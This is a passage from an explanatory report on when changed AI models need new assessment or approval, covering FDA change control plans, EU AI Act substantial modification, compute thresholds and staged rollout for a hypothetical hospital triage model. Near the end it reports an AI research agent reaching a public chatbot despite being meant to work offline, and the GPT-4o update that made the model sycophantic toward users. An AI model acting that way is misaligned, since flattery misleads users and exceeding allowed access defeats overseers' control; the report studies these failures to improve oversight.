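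The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024. A new edition replaced it in August 2025 and recommends the same three parts for a plan: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) lists labelling, the triggers for a new submission and worked scenarios among the new edition's subjects, and the 2024 edition covers them too. The guidance is not binding, but a maker has to follow its own plan once the FDA has authorised it. The law also covers devices without AI, and *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for medical devices in general among the FDA's priorities.

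The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can verify. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or people will carry out the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

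- **Data:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and how it will keep the test data away from training. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers a retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a drift in the inputs.
- **Performance tests:** the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits, all fixed in advance.
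- **Update procedure:** how updates will reach users, what the maker will tell them and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests that makers also consider criteria for returning to an earlier version.

The FDA wants the tests to compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified one. The tests should also cover specifications that the change was not meant to affect but might. This precaution is sensible because fine-tuning often changes answers it was not meant to change, though it covers only behavior written into the specifications.

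In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests control those risks, and considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, a maker that plans to retrain its model and accept images from new cameras would have to consider whether the retrained model still works with those cameras.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device. If the maker cannot resolve the FDA's objections to the plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised. Changing the plan later usually requires a new submission.

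### Which changes fit

A plan can cover retraining on more data of the same kind, new sources of the same type of input, and sometimes better performance for a particular group of the patients the device already serves. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA will consider plans for models that update themselves automatically, but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go.

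The FDA's patient monitor scenario shows how narrow a plan can be. In this scenario, an AI model in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, does not fall more than a set margin below the original device's. If a retrained model meets both conditions, the maker can deploy it without a new submission.

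In another version of the scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this new ability. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission, even though the ability appears to have no downside. Developers of general-purpose models would often face this situation.

In another example, a maker of software that analyses photographs of skin may add new smartphones if their cameras meet the minimum specification in its plan, but it may not switch to thermal cameras or start giving results directly to patients. A maker of software that detects misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays may not extend it to detect collapsed lungs, however accurately it does so, unless the plan included that change.

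### Failed tests and what users are told

If a change fails its acceptance limits and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker has to record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that something unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file, caused the failure. This exception is reasonable, but a maker under pressure could apply it too broadly. The FDA also asks makers who reuse test data to explain how they will prevent the bias that reuse can introduce.

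A planned change can also need a new submission if the maker does not follow the plan's protocol. In the FDA's ventilator scenario, a maker retrains its model as planned but has to use a different reference standard, which is the way of deciding which answers are right. Because this departs from the protocol, the maker needs a new submission. A maker is free not to use its plan at all, but if it departs from the plan, the device is generally adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

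The maker should state in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. The FDA recommends that, after an update, the maker describe what changed, the data behind the change, how the update was carried out and how the device now performs. The maker should not describe changes it has not yet made, since users might think they already have them. The FDA also asks makers to consider whether users can read the new labelling before an update and whether they can decline the update. For the hospital's nurses, the most useful notice would be a list of the kinds of message that the new version sorts differently.

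### A specimen plan for the hospital

The following plan is an illustration with invented numbers. The hospital could use it internally whether or not the FDA would treat its model as a medical device. The plan assumes that the provider keeps the base model available and the hospital can run the reference version, the incumbent and the candidate side by side.

| Part of the plan | Specimen entry |
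|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the fine-tune at most twice a year to recognise newly launched medicines. The base model, prompt, four classes and checking code stay the same. |
| Training data | 6,000 messages about medicines from the previous six months, with nurses' labels |
| Test data | All messages from a six-week shadow run that begins after training ends, about 60,000 in total |
| Labels | Nurses label every message on which the versions disagree, without seeing which version gave which answer, and a random 1,000 on which they agree. |
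| Required benefit | The candidate misplaces at least a tenth fewer messages about new medicines than the incumbent. |
| Side effects | A declared-scope certificate shows that less than 5 percent of decisions on other subjects changed. |
| Stop | If the candidate reaches the limit for any class or repeats a mistake from a past incident, the hospital keeps the incumbent and records the failure. After two failures in a row, it suspends the plan until a full review. |

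The acceptance limits apply to each urgency class separately, measured against the reference version:

| Correct class | Messages in the test | Error counted | Limit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 3,000 | Placed in any lower class | 0.5 percentage points |
| Same day | 9,000 | Placed in "this week" or "routine" | 1 point |
| This week | 18,000 | Placed in "routine" | 2 points |
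| Routine | 30,000 | Placed in any higher class | 2 points |

Routine messages need a limit too, because each one that moves up a queue delays somebody whose message belongs there.

The hospital has to show that the true increase is probably below the limit, so it adds a margin for chance. If $b$ is the number of messages in a class that only the candidate gets wrong, $c$ the number that only the reference version gets wrong and $n$ the number in the test, the candidate passes if

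$$\frac{(b - c) + 1.645\sqrt{b + c}}{n} < \text{limit}$$

The left side is approximately the highest increase consistent with the data, at 95 percent confidence. Suppose the candidate misplaces 22 emergencies that the reference version sorted correctly and corrects 12 that it had misplaced. The left side comes to 0.65 points, so the candidate fails and the incumbent stays in use, even though the net increase is only 10 emergencies out of 3,000, or 0.33 points. If the candidate had misplaced 14 and corrected 16, the left side would have been 0.23 points and the candidate would have passed this test.

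Because of the margin for chance, a candidate that is exactly as good as the reference version can still fail the emergency limit. If the two versions disagree on about 1 percent of emergencies, such a candidate will pass only about five times in six. The hospital could raise those odds with a longer shadow run, but this would delay the update.

The 0.5-point limit is looser than the 0.3 points the nuclear industry's tenth-of-the-margin rule would allow. The looser limit is defensible because specialists approve it in advance, whereas the nuclear rule applies to changes that no regulator has reviewed. Measuring from the reference version also means that two retrainings share one allowance of 0.5 points.

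### Use and results so far

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found predetermined change control plans in only 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 percent). Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, four were in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. Radiology suits these plans because many of its devices answer a narrow question about an image, and experts can check the answers. The FDA did not finalise its guidance on the plans until December 2024, so most of these makers must have written theirs from the draft guidance or from discussions with FDA staff.

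IntuitionLabs quotes a lower share, 10.2 percent of new AI clearances by 2025. That figure is second-hand, and the two counts may have defined the devices or the period differently, so the difference does not establish that use is falling. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, May 2026) reported on a research letter in JAMA Health Forum, in which Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices were not using plans and called this a missed opportunity. That may be true for makers who want to retrain their models, but a maker that does not intend to change its model has no use for a plan, and a maker that does not yet know what it will change cannot write one.

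There is much less evidence on whether plans make devices better or safer. One device updated under a plan is Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. Before release, the developers also had to check that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the previous one for any patient subgroup they examined.

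The subgroup check matters because an update can meet the original targets and still be worse than the version it replaces. For example, if the sensitivity target were 70 percent and the current version had reached 80, an update that scored 72 would meet the target but miss more patients. Fibresolve shows that a developer can carry out a plan with these protections, but one update cannot show how well plans work in general. That would require comparing many devices with and without plans to see how often their updates failed and what happened to patients afterwards.

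The FDA's later reviews may not provide this evidence. When a maker files a new submission, it should summarise the changes made under its plan, but the FDA does not intend to reassess whether those changes were adequate. Once the FDA clears that submission, makers can use the changed device as the comparison for new 510(k)s. A weakness in the original protocol could therefore carry over into later devices, so the first review of the plan is especially important.

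### When an outside provider replaces the model

The specimen plan works because the hospital decides when to retrain and what to change. It would stop working when the provider retired the base model. Anthropic guarantees only about a year of service for its current models, so a plan for two retrainings a year might cover only two retrainings in total. The larger question is whether a device maker could get advance approval to replace the base model.

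Most of the plan would be hard to write. The FDA expects a maker to describe a specific change, but the maker cannot describe a model that does not exist yet. The maker usually cannot say what data the provider will train on or why the architecture will differ. If its test cases have ever been published, it also cannot promise that the provider's training data will exclude them. For the impact assessment, it would have to weigh the model's risks before the model exists.

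The FDA's skin software example suggests a way round some of these problems. That plan sets a minimum specification for the smartphone camera instead of naming each future phone. A maker might similarly ask for approval to use any successor model that meets fixed limits on a fixed test. This is at least arguable for a device that can give only four answers, with code that rejects everything else, because the maker can measure every kind of wrong result. But a language model has no short specification like a camera's, so approval would have to rest entirely on the test. For a device that writes free text to patients, the maker could not list the possible errors, and approving such a plan would amount to approving an unknown product.

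The protocol requires a maker to leave out a change that fails its tests, which works only if the old version is still available. If the provider is about to shut the old model down, a maker whose replacement fails has to withdraw the device or use something else. A credible plan would need a fallback, such as a contract for longer access, a second model that has already passed, or a return to manual work. A maker that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids this problem because it can keep the old version as long as it needs.

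Changes that the provider does not announce are even harder to cover in a plan. The FDA counts any failure to follow the plan as a deviation, even if the maker "cannot" follow it. If a provider changed the model or its filters without notice, the maker could not run the protocol first, and a significant change would probably need a new submission. Pinning the version reduces this risk but does not remove it.

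The FDA has not settled how predetermined change control plans apply to generative AI. Its 2024 guidance covers AI devices in general, but most of the plans it had reviewed by then were for machine-learning devices, and none of the guidance's six worked scenarios involves an outside company replacing the model. On the page for its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*, the FDA says it wants a future update of the list to identify devices that use large language models, and it encourages makers to include the necessary information in their public summaries. Until then, nobody can use the list to count how many such devices have plans. IntuitionLabs has a 2026 guide to an FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices, but discussion papers invite comments and do not set requirements. The FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans in such a paper and took more than five years to issue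 final guidance.

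## When a changed model needs a new assessment or approval

An FDA plan covers only the changes that the maker listed in it. Any other change requires a decision about whether the old approval still holds. Regulators base that decision on different criteria: what the system is for, how much risk it carries, how much training the change took, or how much the output changed. The hospital's repeat-prescription fine-tune is a useful test of each criterion, assuming that it slightly raises overall accuracy but moves some emergencies to the routine queue.

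### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These are mainly safety components of products that other EU laws regulate (Annex I of the Act) and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement (Annex III). Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as those for risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

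Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The amendments of July 2026 did not change this definition, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.

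According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body. The trigger therefore mostly determines how much work a change takes, while the nuclear rule determines who has to approve it.

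The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. A system already in service on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act's preamble treats a "significant change" here as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

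Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so the invented hospital's model would probably be high-risk if the hospital were in the EU. The hospital is the provider because it built the system around a model it bought and put the system into service for its own use. A private hospital that started using the model in 2026 could stay outside the rules as long as it avoided significant design changes. This gives it a reason to keep using an old model, or to describe a large update as a small one.

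### Changes of purpose

A test based on purpose would miss the prescription fine-tune, which does not change what the model is for. Such a test is better at detecting when an existing model is put to a new use. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. If the retailer had changed only the use, rerunning last year's job applications would have produced the same rankings.

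The answer is less clear if the retailer keeps ranking outside applicants but extends the system from entry-level posts to every job it advertises. The use is still recruitment, but more people now depend on the ranking, and the provider never tested the system for senior posts. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance on how far a purpose can expand before the change becomes substantial.

### Changes that affect compliance

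Whether the fine-tune affects compliance depends on how precisely the hospital stated the model's accuracy in the first assessment. If it declared only that the model sorts at least 94 percent of messages correctly, a candidate that scores 95 percent still complies. If it also declared that at most 5 percent of emergencies go to a lower class, a candidate that puts 6 percent of them there doesn't comply. The hospital has to test the candidate on emergencies to find this out, so it does part of the new assessment before it knows whether it needs one.

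The law is also less settled than the definition suggests. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, from the Act's preamble, treats a system as new whenever a change "may affect" its compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Article 3(23) covers only changes that do affect compliance. The difference is large for a model whose side effects nobody can predict, because almost any change to the weights may affect accuracy. The NRC faced the same choice in 1999 and dropped the stricter wording. A court would give more weight to the article than to the preamble, but it is safer for an operator to read the two together and presume that new weights affect compliance until tests show otherwise.

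A new assessment can rely partly on earlier tests. CERRE points to the Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that the modification leaves unaffected. This saves a lot of work for a lift with a new door but much less for a retrained model, because the hospital first has to show which aspects the training did not affect.

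The Commission had not yet published its guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE wrote in June 2026. CERRE proposes that the guidelines include as criteria new functions that bring new or greater risks, and significant changes in performance or in properties such as bias or robustness. It also wants lists of changes that do and do not qualify, and a catalogue of where changes occur, including filters, safety thresholds and arrangements for human oversight as well as the model. Covering more than the model is sensible because changes elsewhere can also increase harm. If the hospital dropped its rule that a nurse glances at every message within four hours, the same model error could do far more harm, even though no software would change.

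### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning in service are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE notes that the changes must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

The preamble describes this kind of learning as automatic adaptation, which does not fit a hospital that retrains its model twice a year and approves each version by hand. But the hospital may not need to rely on Article 43(4), because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned. The hospital's sample plan for retraining on new medicines would probably qualify for this exclusion.

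The main difference from the FDA's system is that a provider that assesses itself also approves its own plan. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. A provider could write "periodic improvements to the model" and then claim to have planned every later update. An entry that vague should not count, since nobody could have assessed what it covers, but the definition sets no minimum level of detail. The same problem arises when a vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath a recruitment system. CERRE says the need for a new assessment depends on whether the initial one anticipated the swap, but a provider can anticipate a swap without knowing anything about the new model.

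An update can also stay within its plan and still cause problems elsewhere. CERRE describes a hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards. It sets tight alarm limits for high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients, to reduce false alarms. The vendor of the risk system retrains it on more recent patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people.

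Suppose the old version rated 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and the new one rates 150. At least 50 patients who would have had tight alarm limits now have loose ones. Loose limits may suit some of them, but the ward system's vendor tested those limits on a low-risk group that did not include these patients. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, and the ward system's software has not changed. Only the hospital can detect the problem, and only by running past cases through both systems together.

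Small updates can also add up to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests checking for this periodically, though it warns about the extra work. The hospital's comparison with its reference version already serves as such a check.

Even a trial can raise the question of whether a changed model needs a new assessment or approval. The Act exempts testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that sending some live users to a new version could count as research or as deployment of a modified system. Article 60 allows real-world tests of high-risk systems under conditions that include a written plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The hospital should therefore decide whether a candidate is a substantial modification before using it for any patient's messages.

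### One third of the original training compute

Companies that supply general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act. They must document their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and presumes it has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

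The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a company does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model, so its updates, however large, do not create a new one. The company must instead keep its documentation current and, for a model with systemic risk, assess that risk continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. This avoids arguments over whether a version is new, but an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would prompt a thorough check only if the company regarded releasing it as a key decision.

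A company that modifies another company's model may become the provider of a new model. This depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute, the amount of arithmetic that training takes, as an indicator. Under this indicator, the company becomes a provider if its modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

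A standard estimate of training compute for a language model is

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) and $D$ the number of tokens it reads in training. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Usama and Qadir's study, on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

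and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Usama and Qadir fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples. Even if each example had 1,000 tokens and the model read it ten times, the total would be 20 million tokens, and the fine-tune would take

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{7}) = 9.6 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is 1/250,000 of the threshold, but the policy version of that fine-tune changed 30.5 percent of the model's decisions outside its declared scope.

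If the modifier trains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out of the two calculations, so the modifier meets the criterion by training on a third as much text as the original developer did. For this model that is 5 trillion tokens. At 200 tokens a message, the hospital would need about 48,000 years to receive that much text from its patients.

The European Commission did not intend the threshold to cover ordinary fine-tunes. It acknowledged that few modifications might meet the threshold in 2025 and called it "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The threshold also allocates legal duties between companies and does not determine whether an update is safe to release. A hospital whose changes fall far below it can still be the provider of a high-risk system, with all of that provider's duties.

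Anyone whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only that modification and the data used for it. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier has to notify the European Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

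Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it, they use a third of the legal thresholds instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. For Llama-3.1-8B, this substitute is about seven times stricter than the threshold based on its actual training compute, so a modifier with a large project has a reason to find out the actual amount. The hospital may not count as the modifier, because it fine-tunes through its provider's service and the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

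### The case for measuring effort

An effort threshold has practical advantages over a test of behaviour. Developers plan and reserve computing capacity before a large training run, so they know in advance whether they will exceed the threshold. A regulator can check a developer's claim about this against hardware records. The threshold also doesn't require an agreed set of test questions, which a developer could train the model to do well on.

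Timing also matters because, by the time a behavioural test shows whether an update needs a new assessment, the developer has already paid for the training and probably promised the update to customers. A failed test therefore creates pressure to repeat it or find an exception. A developer who knows before training that the update will need an assessment can budget for it or plan a smaller change.

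The European Commission also wanted a rule that small companies could apply. It could not list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, and it chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily from the sizes of the model and its training data. Setting the threshold relative to the original model keeps the rule fair between large and small models, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capabilities and says its approach may change.

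Size is probably a sound proxy for very large modifications. Training a model on trillions of additional tokens almost certainly changes it in ways worth examining. Nearly all the errors involve modifications below the size threshold, which is why the hospital's form treats size only as a reason for more review, never for less.

### The Code of Practice and developers' own frameworks

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, a company that signs the code writes a report on each model explaining why its risks are acceptable. The company has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. Further training, access to new tools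 or more computing power for each answer could do this. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it also has to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A model derived from an assessed one can get lighter treatment if the company judges it "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has been through the full process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, and the company must foresee no new route to harm and know of no difference that would increase the risk. Like the like-for-like exemption in chemical plants, this rule depends heavily on what the specification covers. A compressed copy could score lower than the original on tests of dangerous chemistry knowledge but refuse fewer requests for that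 knowledge, which the company would discover only if it also tested refusals.

The code addresses society-wide harm, so it would not cover a hospital's misplaced messages. Even if it had been in force at the time, it might not have led to a new assessment of the sycophantic GPT-4o, because a company that expects a subtle change may see no reason for one.

Developers' own frameworks mostly tie reassessment to greater capability. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new frontier models, major new agents, and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly more capable. It also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the earlier safety reports no longer apply as a result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024, since replaced, required a comprehensive assessment once six months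 of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, or after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods.

The six-month rule is useful because it catches a long run of small updates, even if each one appears to change little. Neither company's trigger was well suited to cases like GPT-4o, where the model became less careful while staying equally capable.

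### Vehicles, banks and drug factories

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates to road vehicles. An authority approves each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the manufacturer also needs a certificate for its procedure for managing updates. For every update, the manufacturer must assess and record whether it affects a system that the approval covers, or adds or alters functions that were not there when the authority approved the vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer goes back to the authority. This works well if engineers can trace which systems an update affects. An update to a neural network that recognises pedestrians is harder to assess, because engineers cannot say which pedestrians the retrained version will recognise differently, but they do know that the update affects pedestrian detection, which is enough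 to send it for review.

In the EU, some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against bad loans. Under Delegated Regulation 529/2014, as the Commission adopted it in 2014, a bank needs approval if a change to a credit model lowers the group's total risk-weighted exposures (its loans, adjusted for how risky they are) by at least 1.5 percent, or lowers the exposures that the model itself covers by at least 15 percent. Suppose a group has risk-weighted exposures of €200 billion, of which its mortgage model covers €30 billion. A change that lowers the mortgage figure by €3.5 billion reduces the model's own exposures by only 11.7 percent, but it reduces the group's total by 1.75 percent, so the bank needs approval. Some kinds of change need approval whatever the figures, and a bank may not split a material change into smaller ones. The bank measures the new model's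 effect on its actual loans, much as the hospital counts changed decisions. But the thresholds count only decreases, since the supervisor's main worry is too little capital, and they use net totals. At the hospital, a net total would let 20 routine messages that move up cancel out 20 emergencies that move down.

In drug manufacturing, the EU's draft Annex 22 would limit critical uses to static models, which do not learn while in use and always give the same output for the same input. A manufacturer could still replace such a model with a retrained one. It would have to evaluate every change to the model, the surrounding system or the process to decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to. Requiring manufacturers to justify skipping a test suits AI models well.

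### Sorting the triggers by what they measure

| What the trigger measures | Where it applies | When the operator can know the answer | Would it catch the prescription fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | EU AI Act, change of intended purpose | Before training | No, because the model's job stays the same |
| Risk | EU AI Act, effect on compliance; Code of Practice; OpenAI's framework; UN Regulation 156; draft Annex 22; the FDA and nuclear rules | Sometimes before training, but reliably only after tests | At the hospital, only if somebody predicts or measures the effect on emergencies |
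| Training effort | The one-third compute criterion; in part, Anthropic's 2024 policy | Mostly before training | No, because the fine-tune is far too small |
| Output | EU bank capital models | After training | Yes, if the hospital counts downgraded emergencies separately |

Only measuring the model's output would reliably catch this fine-tune, but that would miss a change in how the output is used. Suppose the hospital starts using the urgency classes to decide which patients get a home visit. The model is the same, so it gives every stored message the same class as before, and an output test detects no change. But a patient whose message the model wrongly classes as routine now loses a home visit as well as a place in the queue, and nobody has assessed that harm.

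The hospital's form should therefore ask about purpose first, because staff can answer that before any training. A new use, a new base model or an unusually large training run goes straight to full review. Every other change to the weights must still pass the usual comparison with the reference version. Engineers who want to skip that comparison must explain why in writing, as a drug factory would under the draft annex.

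## Releasing an update in stages and reversing it

Tests before release cannot fully show how nurses will react to a candidate model's decisions or how other software will handle them. The hospital therefore moves real messages to the candidate gradually and keeps the existing model running so that it can reverse the change.

### From shadow run to full release

The release starts with the shadow run, in which the candidate processes messages but its answers are not used. Six weeks of it cover 60,000 messages, far more than the candidate will handle when it first receives a small share of traffic. A shadow run misses harm that arises when people act on the answers. For example, the candidate might send a certain kind of message to the "this week" queue, where busy nurses misread it. The nurses who labelled the shadow run would have seen no problem because they read each message more carefully.

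Next, the candidate handles 5 percent of messages, or 500 a week. The hospital should randomly assign patients, rather than individual messages, to a version so that the same version handles all of a patient's messages. The remaining 95 percent serve as a comparison group. If an influenza outbreak makes sorting harder, it affects both versions.

Suppose the candidate leads to a harmful error once in 2,000 messages. The chance of at least one such error in $n$ messages is

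$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{n}$$

Four weeks at 5 percent give 2,000 messages and a 63 percent chance. A 95 percent chance takes about 6,000 messages, or twelve weeks.

These figures hold only if somebody notices each error at once. Suppose the hospital instead learns of an error three weeks later, when the patient is admitted seriously ill. At the end of a four-week stage, it knows only about errors in the first week's 500 messages, and the chance that it has learned of even one is 22 percent. The stage would have to last 15 weeks for that chance to reach 95 percent, or about 27 weeks if half the errors never come to light.

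The delay also determines how many patients come to harm. At full traffic, this candidate causes five harmful errors a week. If it handles a share $s$ of the messages and each error takes $L$ weeks to come to light, the expected number of errors by the time the hospital learns of the first is

$$1 + 5sL$$

With a three-week delay, the expected number of errors is 1.75 at 5 percent of traffic, 8.5 at half and 16 at full release. Releasing to a small share of traffic cannot prevent the first error, but it limits how many follow before anyone knows. Faster detection also limits them. A hospital that learned of every error within a day could release the candidate to everyone and still expect only about 1.7 errors.

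The hospital might set its stages as follows.

| Stage | Messages the candidate decides | Length | Who may move it forward | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | None | 6 weeks | Head of testing | The candidate fails any limit in the plan |
| Small share | 5% | 4 weeks | Senior triage nurse | Six of the first 100 emergencies go to a lower class, or any error has a new kind of result |
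| Half | 50% | 5 weeks | Medical director | A patient comes to serious harm after an error that the incumbent would not have made |
| Full | 100% | Incumbent on standby for 8 weeks | Medical director | As for the half stage |

The stage at half traffic lasts five weeks to allow for the three-week delay in discovering errors. This leaves time to discover errors in the 10,000 messages from the first two weeks, so the hospital has a 99 percent chance of learning of at least one. The three stages before full release take 15 weeks, more than a quarter of the year or so that a provider may keep the base model in service.

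The hospital has to write the stopping rule before the stage begins, and a rule can be too strict to be useful. The incumbent misplaces 2 percent of emergencies, so an equally good candidate has an 87 percent chance of misplacing at least one of 100, and a rule of stopping at the first would usually reject it. A rule of stopping at the sixth would reject that candidate less than 2 percent of the time, but would reject a candidate that misplaces 10 percent about 94 percent of the time. The small-share stage can therefore catch gross failures, while finer differences have to be found in the shadow run.

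The hospital should name a person and a deputy for every decision in the table. Only that person can move the release forward, but any nurse on duty can stop it. An alert has little value if nobody on duty can act on it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a training run on 20 September 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

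Commercial stages can be very short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go to a limited set of organisations first and to paying users over the following days. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reported that it was already reaching Business and Pro customers one day later. A company of OpenAI's size may see more conversations in a day than the hospital sees messages in years, so rare errors will occur within the stage, but people may not recognise them that quickly.

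### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The shorter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. The longer, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company trained, tested and released the update.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launching the model in May 2024. For each update, engineers often tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

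Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably added to the sycophancy. In some cases the model's memory of a user also increased it, although OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

The candidate then went through four kinds of check:

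- **Offline tests** on stored questions, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small number of users** (an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use) suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each candidate, had no instruction to look for sycophancy. Some worried about changes in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

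A few experienced people had a vague doubt about an OpenAI update that had good test results. OpenAI launched it anyway, citing the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but the new reward signal had already trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial even if its answers weren't good for them. The hospital would make the same mistake if it trained a candidate model on nurses' approval and then judged it by asking nurses whether they approved.

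OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It monitored the model over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

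ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Holding the update at 5 percent of them would have limited its reach to about 25 million, but it might not have revealed the fault any sooner, because a longer stage helps only if the measurements can detect the fault. The trial had already exposed a small group to the model, and OpenAI conceded that its measurements were not detailed enough to show the problem.

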